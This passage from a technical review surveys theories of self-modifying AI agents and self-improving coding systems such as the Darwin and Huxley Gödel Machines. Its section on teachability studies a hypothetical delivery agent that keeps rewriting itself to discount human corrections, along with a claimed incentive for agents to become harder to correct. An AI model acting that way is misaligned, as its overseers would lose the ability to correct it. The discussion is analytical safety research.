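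The agent can also choose the best action. With discounting, it can estimate each action's value to any precision, but estimates alone can't establish that two values are exactly equal, so a program that waited until one action was clearly better might never finish. A query like the one in matching pennies avoids this, because the oracle may give either answer when the values are equal.

Players whose priors contain a grain of truth may still never approach an equilibrium if they don't know what game they are playing. Leike and colleagues show this with two Bayesian players who play matching pennies forever. One repeats heads, heads, tails, and the other always plays heads. The second player wins one round in three, though always playing tails would win two in three. Like AIXI with its fixed routine, it never tries tails, because its prior gives a high probability to losing all future rewards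 if it does.

Thompson sampling avoids this by having the agent draw a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, act for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then draw again. Leike and colleagues prove that if every agent does this in any computable environment, the probability that each agent's policy is within any given margin of the best reply approaches 1 over time. But the best reply is judged from the agent's present situation, so a planner whose experiments have wrecked all its vans meets this standard because no policy could do better now.

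In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) complete the solution for known games. The 2016 paper claimed that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies to its agents but did not construct the class of strategies that the theorem needs. Wyeth and colleagues construct this class and prove that Bayesian players in a known repeated game approach an equilibrium without deliberate exploration. They also remove the 2016 paper's requirement that each player know that the others are Bayesian, and they extend reflective oracles to programs with more than two possible outputs.

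In matching pennies, Wyeth and colleagues' players end up randomising, even though a Bayesian always has a deterministic best reply. That reply may lie outside the class that contains the oracle-based one. They concede that the result is only as natural as giving all players the same oracle. That seems a strong assumption for planners built by rival firms, because the firms' approximations may not converge to the same oracle.

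### Predicting one's own actions

These agents still treat their own policy as separate from the environment they are uncertain about. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* removes this separation by using hypotheses that generate both the agent's actions and its percepts. The paper calls each such hypothesis a universe. The agent starts with a prior weight $w(\lambda)$ for each universe $\lambda$, and it updates on its own actions as well as on what it observes:

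$$w(\lambda \mid h, a) = w(\lambda \mid h)\, \frac{\lambda(a \mid h)}{\rho(a \mid h)}$$

Here $h$ is the history, $a$ is the action, and $\rho$ is the weighted average of all the universes' predictions. The formula is undefined if $\rho(a \mid h)$ is zero, which happens when the agent is certain it will not take $a$. The paper therefore assumes that $\rho$ gives every history a positive probability. Including one universe in which everything happens at random is enough to guarantee this.

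An agent of this kind can learn about others from its own actions. Suppose two planners must each decide whether to share a depot. If both share, each gets 0.6, and if both refuse, each gets 0.2. If only one shares, it gets 0 and the other gets 1. The planner believes with probability $c$ that the other runs the same program and will do the same as it does. Otherwise, it expects the other to share or refuse with equal probability. It also considers itself equally likely to share in either case, so its choice doesn't change $c$. The two actions are then worth

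$$\text{share: } 0.6c + 0.3(1-c) \qquad\qquad \text{refuse: } 0.2c + 0.6(1-c)$$

Sharing is better when $c$ is above 3/7 (about 43%). A causal decision theorist would refuse for any $c$, because refusing gives a better result whatever the other planner does. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses evidential decision theory instead, partly because it allows this kind of cooperation and partly because current AI models estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily represent causal interventions.

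Even before it has any evidence, an agent's prior can favour universes where other agents are similar to it. If shorter descriptions get more weight, as in Solomonoff's prior, the description of a universe with two copies of a 1,000-bit planner needs to include the planner only once. If the second planner is instead a particular unrelated one of the same length, the description may need almost 1,000 more bits, which would give that universe far less weight. The paper proves that under such a prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment. This gives the agent a reason to expect some similarity, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular rival is similar enough to cooperate.

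The main convergence theorem assumes that the prior contains a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives nonzero weight to the actual universe, including the agent itself. The agent's predictions of its future actions and percepts then converge to the true probabilities with probability 1, even if other agents keep learning and changing their behaviour. With several such agents, the paper proves that they come to play something close to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is optimal given its beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are to it. Those beliefs may still be wrong about actions it never takes. Convergence to an equilibrium based on the true similarities requires further conditions.

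The assumption is harder to satisfy than in ordinary Bayesian learning, because changing the prior may change how the agent acts, and therefore change the true universe. Including every computable universe in the prior doesn't work, because the agent's own policy is not computable. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* offers two solutions. One uses a reflective oracle, and the other uses a new "reflective universal inductor", a predictor whose hypotheses include programs that use the predictor itself. The paper proves that such a predictor exists.

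An agent that predicts its own actions can also compare today's actions by assuming that it will later act as it predicts, rather than that it will always do what is best. When AIXI evaluates the command that makes the planner leave the vans parked, it assumes that it will still choose the best action tomorrow. If a self-predicting planner expects a 90% chance that it will leave the vans parked after the command, and its usual success rate of 0.7 otherwise, it values each later day at only 0.07.

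The paper also describes an agent that searches over all its possible future policies and ignores its self-predictions while planning. This agent seems to repeat AIXI's mistake. The agent that uses its self-predictions avoids the mistake only if those predictions are right before anyone gives the command, and the convergence theorem does not guarantee this for a command the agent has never received. Having a copy might help, because if the copy received the command on another server and parked its vans, the agent would have evidence about what it would do itself.

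### Beliefs about which programs the world runs

*Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) proposes a theory whose hypotheses are about the state of the physical world and the results of computations, instead of starting from actions and observations. Different hypotheses may describe the physical state differently, for example as particles or as fields. The agent then has to find itself in that world as one of the programs the world runs.

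To do this, it needs a test of whether the world is running a given program. Kosoy and Appel call theirs the bridge transform. Suppose the planner doesn't know whether a program will output "north" or "south". Under one hypothesis, a van goes in whichever direction the program outputs. Anyone who saw the van could tell what the output was, so under this hypothesis the world must be running the program. Under another hypothesis, the van goes north whatever the output is. Seeing the van then reveals nothing about the output, so the world may not be running the program.

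The test works only if the agent has Knightian uncertainty about the output. An ordinary Bayesian that already knows the result of a calculation has only one case to consider, so by this test the world would be running almost every program all the time. Kosoy and Appel therefore need credal sets for this test as well as for protection against the worst case.

The agent's utility depends on which computations the world runs and what their results are. The theory's monotonicity principle, an unusual restriction, forbids the agent from preferring that fewer computations run. Roughly, this is because the test can show that the world must be running a program but never that it isn't. An agent that plans for the worst case would have to assume that any computation it disliked was running whatever it did, so the dislike could never affect its choices.

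People's preferences don't seem to work like this. Most people would rather nobody ran a detailed simulation of a person in pain, even if nothing else ran in its place. In a review of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* about a year later, Kosoy called this the strongest objection to the theory. Every solution she knew required "biting a strange philosophical bullet", but the theory was still her best guess about how an agent should reason about a world that contains it. She also expected sufficiently advanced minds to be of roughly this type. She concedes the objection without answering it, which leaves a serious gap in a theory that might one day specify what an AI system values.

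### Computability, copies and rewrites

Reflective oracles have the clearest result on computability, since a program can approximate one in the limit, although it can't compute how close its current approximation is. An embedded predictor built on such an oracle should inherit this property. A simplified version may be closer to practice, because one neural network can already predict both an AI agent's actions and its observations. However, nothing guarantees that such a network has a grain of truth. Infra-Bayesian physicalism is probably the furthest from a usable algorithm. Kosoy reported in her review that its open problems had seen little progress because she had mostly worked on regret bounds for infra-Bayesian bandits, where the agent is still separate from its environment.

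The approaches differ most in how they treat copies of an agent. Two of Fallenstein and colleagues' agents would refuse to share the depot, even if they were identical, because each reasons causally and treats the other's choice as fixed. The embedded predictor shares if it is confident enough that the other planner will share too. In Kosoy and Appel's theory, an agent is a program, and a choice is an output of that program wherever the world runs it. Two exact copies should therefore share without estimating $c$. The agent's utility in this theory depends on whether a computation runs, not on how many times, so a second copy that performs the same computation adds nothing.

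Reflective oracles do little to solve the problem of trusting a cleverer successor. An agent with the oracle can find the probability of each of its successor's actions to any precision if the successor uses the same oracle, but the Vingean principle concerns successors whose actions the agent cannot predict. The oracle also permits endless delay, as in the procrastination paradox. The embedded predictor can represent a successor as a change in its own future actions, but it has to predict that change correctly before making it.

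In infra-Bayesian physicalism, the agent's utility function depends on which programs the world runs. A rewrite changes which programs run, so the utility function needs no special rule to account for it. Under the monotonicity principle, however, running an additional program can't make a world worse. The planner therefore can't rank a world that runs the mileage-minimising replacement below a world that runs all the same programs except the replacement. It can only prefer to avoid the replacement if doing so lets better programs run.

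## When does self-modification destroy the ability to learn?

The agents in earlier sections can rewrite their policies, goals or code, but most theorems about them assume that how they learn stays fixed. A route planner that rewrites the part of itself that learns from delivery records breaks this assumption, and it might lose the ability to learn. Statistical learning theory can be used to study this risk. It uses probability to describe where examples come from, and it requires neither a prior nor coherent beliefs. Its theorems give upper bounds on how often a rule that fits old examples will be wrong about new ones.

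### How many examples are enough?

Suppose the planner has to predict which parcels will be late. Each example is a parcel's details together with the outcome, and the planner picks a rule from a class $H$ of possible rules. The true error $R(h)$ is the probability that rule $h$ is wrong about a new parcel from the same distribution as the examples. A class is PAC learnable (for "probably approximately correct") if there is a learning algorithm and a number of examples $m(\varepsilon, \delta)$ such that, for every distribution, the rule $\hat h$ it learns from that many independent examples satisfies

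$$R(\hat h) \le \inf_{h \in H} R(h) + \varepsilon \quad \text{with probability at least } 1 - \delta$$

The planner only has to find a rule nearly as good as the best in its class, which may itself be poor. The guarantee is "distribution-free" because the same number of examples must be enough for every distribution.

The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, measures the capacity of a class of rules, or how many different patterns it can fit. It is the size of the largest set of examples that the rules can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "late if the distance is more than $c$ kilometres" have dimension 1. They can label a single parcel either late or on time, depending on $c$, but if one parcel travels 3 km and another 8 km, no value of $c$ makes the nearer one late and the farther one on time. Rules of the form "late if the distance is between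 $a$ and $b$" have dimension 2.

By a standard bound due to Vapnik, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no rule in a class of dimension $d$ has a true error that exceeds its error on $m$ training examples by more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{d\left(\ln\frac{2m}{d} + 1\right) + \ln\frac{4}{\delta}}{m}}$$

With $\delta = 0.05$, keeping this gap to 0.1 takes about 8,900 examples at dimension 10 and about 840,000 at dimension 1,000. A planner that handles 40 parcels a day would take about seven months to collect 8,900 examples and about 58 years to collect 840,000. These figures are for the worst-case distribution, and most distributions need fewer examples.

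### Five ways to change how an agent learns

*On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) applies this theory to an agent that can change how it learns. It divides the possible changes into five "axes".

| Axis | What the agent changes | Example for the planner |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | How it fits a rule to the data | It trains in smaller steps |
| Representational | Which rules it can consider | It adds rules that combine distance and weather |
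| Architectural | How information flows through its model | It adds layers to a neural network |
| Substrate | The machine and memory it runs on | It moves to a chip with little memory |
| Metacognitive | How it selects and approves changes | It tests replacements for longer |

The agent makes a change when it can prove, from the data it already has, that the change immediately raises its utility. Unlike the realistic agent of Everitt and colleagues, it does not consider how the change will affect its later performance. A change can therefore raise the agent's utility now while weakening the guarantee about new cases. Wang and colleagues call this the utility-learning tension.

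### The capacity theorem

A class of rules is reachable if some series of accepted changes would lead the agent to it. The main theorem is that distribution-free learning survives self-modification if and only if there is a limit on the dimension of the reachable classes:

$$\sup_{H' \text{ reachable}} \mathrm{VC}(H') < \infty$$

One direction of the proof uses an upper bound like Vapnik's. If every reachable class has dimension at most $K$, then a sample large enough for dimension $K$ is large enough for any class the agent reaches.

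For the other direction, suppose the agent can reach classes of any dimension, and its designers hope that 500 examples will always be enough. Some reachable class has dimension 1,000, so there are 1,000 kinds of parcel that its rules can label in every possible way. Suppose these kinds are equally common, and a coin toss decides whether each kind is always late or always on time. Five hundred examples cover at most half of the kinds, and the agent can only guess about the rest. On average it is therefore wrong about at least a quarter of new parcels, even though the class contains a rule that is never wrong. The same argument works for any other number of examples, using a class with twice that dimension.

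The formula leaves out a necessary condition, which is that the dimension of all the reachable rules together must stay limited. A class that contains a single rule has dimension 0, but an agent that can reach every such class can reach every possible rule. It could pick one that reproduces its records exactly but is useless for new parcels. Wang and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that all the reachable classes lie within one fixed family of limited dimension.

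Limited capacity is also not sufficient. The proof assumes that the agent still picks the rule that fits its data best, and a planner that rewrote its algorithm to ignore the data would stop learning even though its capacity had not changed. Wang and colleagues prove a similar result about memory. If the planner moves to a machine with 8 bits of lasting memory, it can end its training in only 256 states, so it can hold at most 256 rules. There are infinitely many distance thresholds, so some pairs of thresholds must lead it to the same rule. If all parcels travel distances between two such thresholds, that rule will fail for at least one of the two thresholds, even though the class of threshold rules still has dimension 1.

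The paper also describes how an agent could destroy its own ability to learn. The agent's utility function rewards a good fit to the data and adds a bonus for capacity. Some available change always raises the dimension by at least one while still fitting the data. Every such change provably raises the agent's utility, so it keeps making them. The argument depends mainly on the bonus. Without it, an agent that already fits its data perfectly would gain nothing from another change, and a penalty for computing time would give it a reason to stop. The result shows that a badly chosen utility function can have this effect, but not that a typical one will.

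### The Two-Gate rule

As a safeguard, Wang and colleagues propose that the agent accept a change only if it passes two tests. The capacity gate requires the new rule to belong to a family of dimension at most $K$ that the designers fixed in advance. The validation gate compares the old and new rules on examples that the agent did not train on. Let $\hat R_V$ be the error on these examples, and let $\varepsilon_V$ be a margin large enough that, with high probability, $\hat R_V$ is within $\varepsilon_V$ of the true error for every rule in the family at once. The new rule must then satisfy

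$$\hat R_V(h_{\text{new}}) \le \hat R_V(h_{\text{old}}) - (2\varepsilon_V + \tau)$$

Even if the old rule is better than it looked by $\varepsilon_V$ and the new one is worse than it looked by the same amount, the true error falls by at least $\tau$. If $\tau = 0.01$, the planner starts with an error of 30%, and the best rule in the family has an error of 10%, the planner can accept at most 20 changes.

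The capacity gate lets the agent reuse the same validation examples for every change. Without it, an agent that tried enough changes could find one that passed by luck. The tradeoff is that the test is very demanding. By Vapnik's bound, a cap of 10 and about 8,900 validation examples give a margin of roughly 0.1, so a change would have to cut the measured error by more than 20 percentage points. Reducing the margin to 0.01 would take about 1.4 million examples.

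Wang and colleagues also claim that the final rule will be almost as good as the best one in the whole family. This does not seem to follow, because a planner whose only rule is "no parcel is late", and which never proposes a change, complies with both gates but may stay far from the best rule.

The cap may rise as data accumulate, and the paper suggests making it proportional to $\sqrt{m}$. If $K = \sqrt{m}$, the error gap shrinks roughly like $\sqrt{K/m}$, from 0.1 at 10,000 examples to 0.03 at a million, ignoring constants and logarithms. Capacity can grow without limit as long as the data grow faster. This seems a more useful condition than the theorem's fixed limit for an agent that keeps collecting data. The fixed limit matters when designers need to know in advance how many examples will be enough.

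### What the experiments measured

Wang and colleagues tried the rule on small artificial problems. In the first, they used 150 training examples, 60 validation examples and 1,000 test examples, and let the agent raise the degree of a polynomial model step by step to a maximum of 30. A "destructive" policy that accepted every increase unless it worsened the training error ended with a test error of 0.409, compared with 0.350 for the Two-Gate policy. The listed settings include flipping 35% of the labels at random. If the test labels were also flipped, as the description suggests, 0.35 is about the best any rule could achieve.

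It is less clear whether the capacity gate contributed to this result. The cap was 31, the VC dimension of degree-30 polynomial rules in one variable, so the validation gate alone may have rejected the bad changes. The settings also include a constant of 0.10 for the VC bound. With a constant of 1, 60 validation examples would have given $2\varepsilon_V \approx 1.5$, but no change can reduce an error rate by more than 1.

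The second experiment kept the class of rules fixed and varied how long the agent trained. For training in small steps, the paper derives an upper limit on the expected gap between training and test error, proportional to the sum of the step sizes divided by the number of examples. The gap stayed small under a policy that stopped training when this sum reached 2.5, but it was larger and persisted under a policy that continued for 50,000 steps.

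### Why large networks learn anyway

The capacity theorem assumes independent examples from an unchanging distribution, which a working planner rarely has. If the planner stops using the north road, it gets no more examples from there, and its new routes may change the traffic on the other roads. Unlike this theorem, the regret bounds for infra-Bayesian agents allow the environment to react to the agent.

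The theorem also covers the worst possible distribution, and real data are usually much easier to learn from. In 2016, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained a neural network with about 1.6 million adjustable numbers, or parameters, on 50,000 images. With random labels, the network memorised them all, so its capacity was too large for a VC bound to guarantee anything useful. Yet when trained on the correct labels, it classified more than 85% of new images correctly. Wang and colleagues suggest the number of parameters as a practical measure of capacity. By that measure, the Two-Gate rule with a cap of $\sqrt{50{,}000}$, or about 224, would have rejected this network.

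The paper responds that a single oversized network may generalise well, but an agent that expands its capacity over hundreds of changes accumulates a risk that no favourable tendency of training can remove. It does not prove this, and its experiments with small polynomial models cannot test it. Developers have enlarged their language models many times without destroying the models' ability to predict new text, although they also enlarged the training data.

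If an agent can reach classes of unlimited capacity, a good fit to its existing data does not by itself guarantee that it will predict new cases well, so its designers need some other reason for confidence. They could test each replacement on fresh examples. If the replacement is chosen before the test, 1,000 independent examples are enough to measure its error to within about 0.043 with 95% probability, whatever its capacity. But the test does not measure how well the replacement will learn later.

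### An agent that marks its own work

The capacity theorem assumes that the examples come with correct answers. A self-improving agent may have to judge its own attempts, and Chojecki (2025), in *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play*, studies how errors in that judgement affect the agent's progress. He divides the process into a generator that produces attempts, a verifier that scores them, and an updater that uses the scores to change the agent's parameters. If the verifier gives every attempt the same score, the expected change in the parameters is zero.

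Let $g^*$ be the direction in which a small change in the parameters would raise the agent's true score fastest. The actual update points in the direction

$$\hat g = \rho\, g^* + \text{generator noise} + \text{verifier noise} + \text{bias}$$

where $\rho$ measures how well the verifier's scores match the true ones. The agent moves a distance proportional to the step size $\eta$, and a number $L$ limits how sharply the slope of the true score can change along the way. Chojecki proves that the true score rises on average if the bias is negligible, the two noises are unrelated, the step is small enough for his approximation to hold, and

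$$\rho > \frac{\eta L}{2}\left(\rho^2 + \frac{1}{\mathrm{SNR}(\mathcal G)} + \frac{1}{\mathrm{SNR}(\mathcal V)}\right)$$

In this variance inequality, SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of $g^*$ divided by the average squared size of the generator's or verifier's noise.

Suppose $\rho = 1$ and $\eta L = 0.2$. The two noise terms must then total less than 9. If the generator's term is 5 and the planner judges its own routes with the same amount of noise, the total is 10 and the condition fails. An exact verifier, such as the rules of Go, adds no noise, so the total stays at 5 and the condition holds. Averaging four verifiers with independent errors would reduce their term to 1.25, for a total of 6.25, which also satisfies the condition. Chojecki calls the first case the Hallucination Barrier and advises developers whose training has stalled to strengthen the verifier rather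 than the generator.

Both kinds of noise count equally in the inequality, but he prefers the verifier because in practice unit tests, proof checkers or several judges can make its scores more reliable. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so an agent that fails it may still improve. If the planner halves its step size, the limit on the noise terms rises from 9 to 19, and its own noisy judgements become good enough to satisfy the inequality. As long as $\rho$ is positive, some step size satisfies the inequality for any finite amount of noise, so in this model noise slows improvement but does not make it impossible.

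Bias seems the more serious obstacle, and the theorem assumes there is none. A planner that doesn't know a bridge is closed will propose routes across it and score them highly in every round, so averaging more rounds won't help. Chojecki acknowledges that a verifier built from the same model inherits the generator's blind spots. He also warns that $\rho$ can fall as an agent optimises an imperfect measure of success. An agent could therefore keep its capacity within the Two-Gate limit and still teach itself the wrong thing.

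### Competent but hard to correct

Wang, Dorchen and Jin consider human corrections rather than prediction errors in their position paper *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (June 2026). They call an agent teachable if, after any series of self-modifications its controls permit, it can still take in new information from people and use it in later decisions. Of the original five axes, they keep representation, the learning algorithm and the approval of changes, and replace architecture and substrate with memory and reward.

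One example is a parcel-delivery agent that learns from both task rewards and human corrections, and repeatedly reduces the weight it gives to the corrections. Suppose a correction at first moves the agent's estimate halfway to the right value, and each rewrite cuts this effect by a tenth of its current size. After 20 rewrites, the same correction moves the estimate only 6% of the way. The agent may still deliver parcels well, and its capacity has not changed, so neither a test of its current behaviour nor the capacity gate would reveal the problem.

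Too much capacity can also weaken corrections, because a very flexible model can store each one as an exception without changing its general rule. If the planner's designers tell it not to leave parcels outside at ten particular addresses, it might memorise those ten and continue to leave parcels outside everywhere else. Wang and colleagues therefore propose testing whether a small batch of corrections changes behaviour in related cases, and reserving some of the model's adaptable parts for future corrections so that ordinary training can't use them up.

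Wang and colleagues suggest that agents may have an incentive to become less teachable, because corrections can lower the utility an agent expects. Everitt and colleagues support this in one idealised case, with an observation about agents that are supposed to learn their utility function. For trained systems, Wang and colleagues cite evidence that neural networks can lose the ability to learn from new experience during long training, even without modifying themselves. Their own evidence is a small artificial study in which visible competence stayed nearly the same while corrections became less effective. They do not present it as a test of any deployed system.

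### When the concepts change

A correction can also fail because the agent no longer has the concept that the correction refers to. Suppose the planner's records distinguish parcels that drivers handed to someone from parcels they left outside. If the distinction doesn't help predict delivery times, the planner may merge the two into "delivered" to save memory. The new class of rules has lower capacity, so it passes the capacity gate. If the planner's predictions also improve enough, the change passes the validation gate.

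Later, the designers tell the planner that leaving parcels outside is unacceptable. If the two kinds of delivery are equally common and the planner has no other information that separates them, it cannot distinguish the corrections from random noise, and any rule it can express will misjudge half of the deliveries. PAC learning still works in the formal sense, because the planner can find a rule close to the best in its class, but that best rule now has an error of 50%.

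The same change can affect the planner's goal. *Model-based Utility Functions* points out that if an agent's utility depends on a model of the world it has not yet learned, designers must first write the utility as a specification to be matched to structures in that model. A specification such as "count the parcels that reach a person" might match one structure before the rewrite and a different one, or none, afterwards. A proof that the agent kept the text of the specification would therefore not show that it kept the goal.

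Sam Eisenstat's 2025 theory of condensation offers a partial reason to expect two agents' concepts to match. Ordinary compression makes the whole record as short as possible. Condensation also requires that the agent can recover any part of the record without reading much irrelevant material. Information that concerns several parts should then go in a separate, shared entry.

Suppose two drivers' logs each contain one bit about the day's weather, which is the same in both, and one bit about a fault in that driver's van. If the weather bit and the two fault bits are independent, each log contains 2 bits of information and the two together contain 3. Three ways to store the logs compare as follows.

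| What the agent stores | Bits to read for one log | Bits to read for both |
|---|---|---|
| Two complete logs | 2 | 4 |
| Both logs in a single shared entry | 3 | 3 |
| One shared entry for the weather and one entry for each fault | 2 | 3 |

Of the arrangements listed, only the last reaches the minimum in both columns. Any other arrangement that does so must have a one-bit shared entry that can be recovered from either log alone. Since the logs have only the weather in common, this entry must record the weather, perhaps under a different name or with 0 and 1 reversed. Two planners whose arrangements reach both minimums can therefore translate each other's weather entry, even if they run different code. Eisenstat extends the result to larger collections of variables and to nearly optimal arrangements, for which the translation is approximate.

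If a planner and its successor both organise their information well, a goal stated in the planner's concepts may translate into the successor's. But this result applies to agents that describe the same data, divided into the same parts. It does not cover a successor that no longer distinguishes handing over a parcel from leaving it outside, because the successor's model contains nothing that corresponds to that distinction.

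## What have these frameworks contributed to work on actual AI systems?

AI developers already face a version of the route planner's choice, because AI systems now write much of the code that goes into their successors. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published that June, describes AI doing a growing share of AI development. It adds that no system can yet design and develop its own successor without people, and that such a system is not inevitable.

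The share of code written by AI overstates its effect on progress. Anthropic's engineers produce about eight times as much code as before, but according to The Decoder the company warns that this exaggerates the gain, and 130 staff surveyed reported a median boost of four times. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) quotes the company's August 2026 risk report as finding that research is significantly faster with AI, but not yet twice as fast.

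These figures can all be true. If writing code takes half of a project's time and becomes eight times faster, the project takes $0.5 + 0.5/8 = 0.5625$ of its former time, so it is only about 1.8 times faster. This is an example of Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of the code now holds the company back.

Surveys are also weak evidence. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the claims about automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. It criticised a staff survey for its size, framing and coarse questions, and noted that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating all of it.

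If human review is the bottleneck, developers have a reason to let a program decide which changes to accept. Three research systems show how such a program can use tests to decide. They are named after the Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts with a simple coding agent. The agent consists of a language model and a Python program that gives the model instructions and two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. The agent can rewrite the program, but the model stays fixed.

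In each of 80 rounds, the system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few children. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its code. The child enters the archive if it compiles and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. Two of the best agent's ancestors, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents, so a rule that rejected every lower-scoring child would have ended that lineage before it produced the best agent.

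The main test was SWE-bench Verified, in which the agent has to repair real faults in Python projects. The best agent's score on a subset of these tasks rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had learned, for example, to edit single lines instead of whole files, and to make several attempts and have a model choose the best.

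Some of this improvement carries over to other tasks. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as high as the agent that evolved on Polyglot. The gain was smaller for the agent that evolved on Polyglot, whose score on SWE-bench rose from 20.0% to 24.5%.

None of this is guaranteed. The design assumes that an agent which scores better on coding tasks will also be better at improving itself, since both involve editing code. The agents also cannot change how the system picks parents or maintains the archive. *Hyperagents* (2026) points out that the step that generates instructions for each change was also handcrafted, and presents a version that can edit this step. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) adds that one fixed program with access to the same model and test results could simulate the whole run, no matter how the agents edit themselves.

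The agents may not even be learning from their failures. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) argues that a higher final score does not show that any single edit was aimed at the failure that prompted it. It cites an experiment on automatic prompt-writing in which deliberately wrong labels worked about as well as correct ones. Generic good advice, combined with a test that discards bad versions, could explain much of the improvement.

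### The Huxley-Gödel Machine

A coding agent that performs well may still produce descendants that perform poorly. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system first released in 2025, compared the score that the Darwin Gödel Machine uses to pick parents with the best result later achieved by each agent's descendants. The correlation was 0.29 on SWE-bench and 0.38 on Polyglot.

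Their system judges an agent by its whole clade, which means the agent and all its descendants. It adds up the tasks they passed and failed:

$$\text{clade score} = \frac{\text{passes in the clade}}{\text{passes} + \text{failures in the clade}}$$

Suppose agent A passes 5 of 10 tasks, and its two children pass 3 of 10 each. Agent B passes only 4 of 10, but its children pass 6 and 7. A has the better score, but B's clade has passed 17 of 30 tasks and A's only 11, so the system will usually develop B further. It chooses by Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible success rate for each clade from its record and expands the clade with the highest draw. A clade with few tests can therefore still be chosen.

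The clade score's correlation with later success was 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot when agents with more tests were given more weight. Without this weighting, its advantage on SWE-bench shrinks to 0.51 against 0.41.

As before, a child does not have to beat its parent to stay in the tree. At the end, the system returns the agent with the strongest evidence of a high score, taking into account how many tests it has had. With 800 task evaluations, the best agent improved from 40.0% to 56.7% on 60 SWE-bench tasks, while the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 53.3% from the same start. The difference is only two tasks (34 against 32), which could easily be luck. The difference in computing time is more convincing, as the system used 517 processor-hours and the Darwin Gödel Machine used 1,231.

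A longer run on all 500 tasks raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%. Because the search had used those same tasks, Wang and colleagues also tested the resulting agent on 207 unseen tasks from a related benchmark. It solved 83, compared with 72 for the initial agent and 82 for the leading human-designed agent, all using the same language model.

A theorem about this system states that access to the true value of a clade, meaning the expected quality of the best agent it will produce, is sufficient to implement the Gödel machine. The theorem assumes that only the final agent matters, tests can be repeated under identical conditions, each modification uses one unit of a fixed budget, and finding proofs requires no resources.

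The theorem seems to leave most of the difficulty unsolved, because it assumes an oracle that reports how well an agent's descendants will turn out, which is what the planner needs to know about a successor it cannot predict. The actual system has only an estimate based on past tests, and the theorem does not limit how wrong that estimate can be.

Later results confirm that gains may not transfer. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) reran the Huxley-Gödel Machine with a newer language model, and its score on the 60 tasks rose from 68.3% to 73.3%. But an agent it evolved on Polyglot scored 13.3% on a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where its ancestor had scored 16.7%. Their own system, which can base an edit on a single failure or on a comparison of two attempts, reached 78.3% on the 60 tasks and 26.7% on SWE-bench Pro. They state that even good evidence doesn't guarantee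 a correct or general edit, because a language model still writes the edit. Their computing budget allowed only a few independent runs.

Comparing scores between papers is also risky. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) notes that the published scores for these systems come from different language models and different subsets of tasks.

### The Statistical Gödel Machine

A commenter on Payor's chocolate problem suggested reducing the risk at each handover. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses the same principle in its acceptance rule. It also derives its probabilities from fresh random tests, which provides the reason to trust them that Payor asked for.

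Let $U$ be a program's average score on a fixed distribution of tasks. At attempt $k$, the system may replace the old program only if a statistical test supports $U(\text{new}) > U(\text{old})$. The test must have a probability of at most $\alpha_k$ of passing a program that is no better. One possible schedule is

$$\alpha_k = \frac{0.05}{k(k+1)}$$

which permits a risk of 2.5% on the first attempt, 0.83% on the second and 0.42% on the third. These add up to 5% over an endless series. The probability that the system *ever* accepts a change that is no improvement is therefore at most 5%, even if each candidate depends on the results of earlier tests.

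Suppose the planner and its replacement both handle the same random orders, and on 100 of them one succeeds and the other fails. If the replacement is no better, it should win each of those 100 with a probability of at most one half. To pass on the first attempt, it must win at least 61. The threshold rises to 63 on the second attempt and 67 on the tenth.

Another version of the test lets the system look at the results as they arrive. A bettor starts with 1 dollar and stakes a fixed fraction of its money on the replacement in each comparison. If the replacement is no better, the chance that the bettor ever reaches $1/\alpha_k$ dollars is at most $\alpha_k$. On the first attempt, the system would accept the replacement once the bettor reaches 40 dollars. Logical induction uses a similar idea, that no trader should be able to get rich by betting against sound beliefs, but this test comes from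 ordinary statistics.

Wu and colleagues tried the rule on a routine that calculates areas under curves. In each of 40 rounds, the system could change how finely the routine divides the curve. They ran the experiment 2,000 times with each acceptance rule.

| Acceptance rule | Runs with a change that was no improvement | Final success rate | Comparisons per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight quick comparisons | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
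| A 5% test for each change | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Shrinking risk | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |

Testing clearly helped here, but the shrinking schedule did no better than a simpler rule that allows a 5% risk every time. In a second set of simulations, the schedule reduced the share of runs with a false acceptance from 3–4% to about 0.2%, but it also rejected more useful changes and ended with lower scores in all four settings. Most of the false acceptances it prevented were of changes that made no difference, so preventing them gained little.

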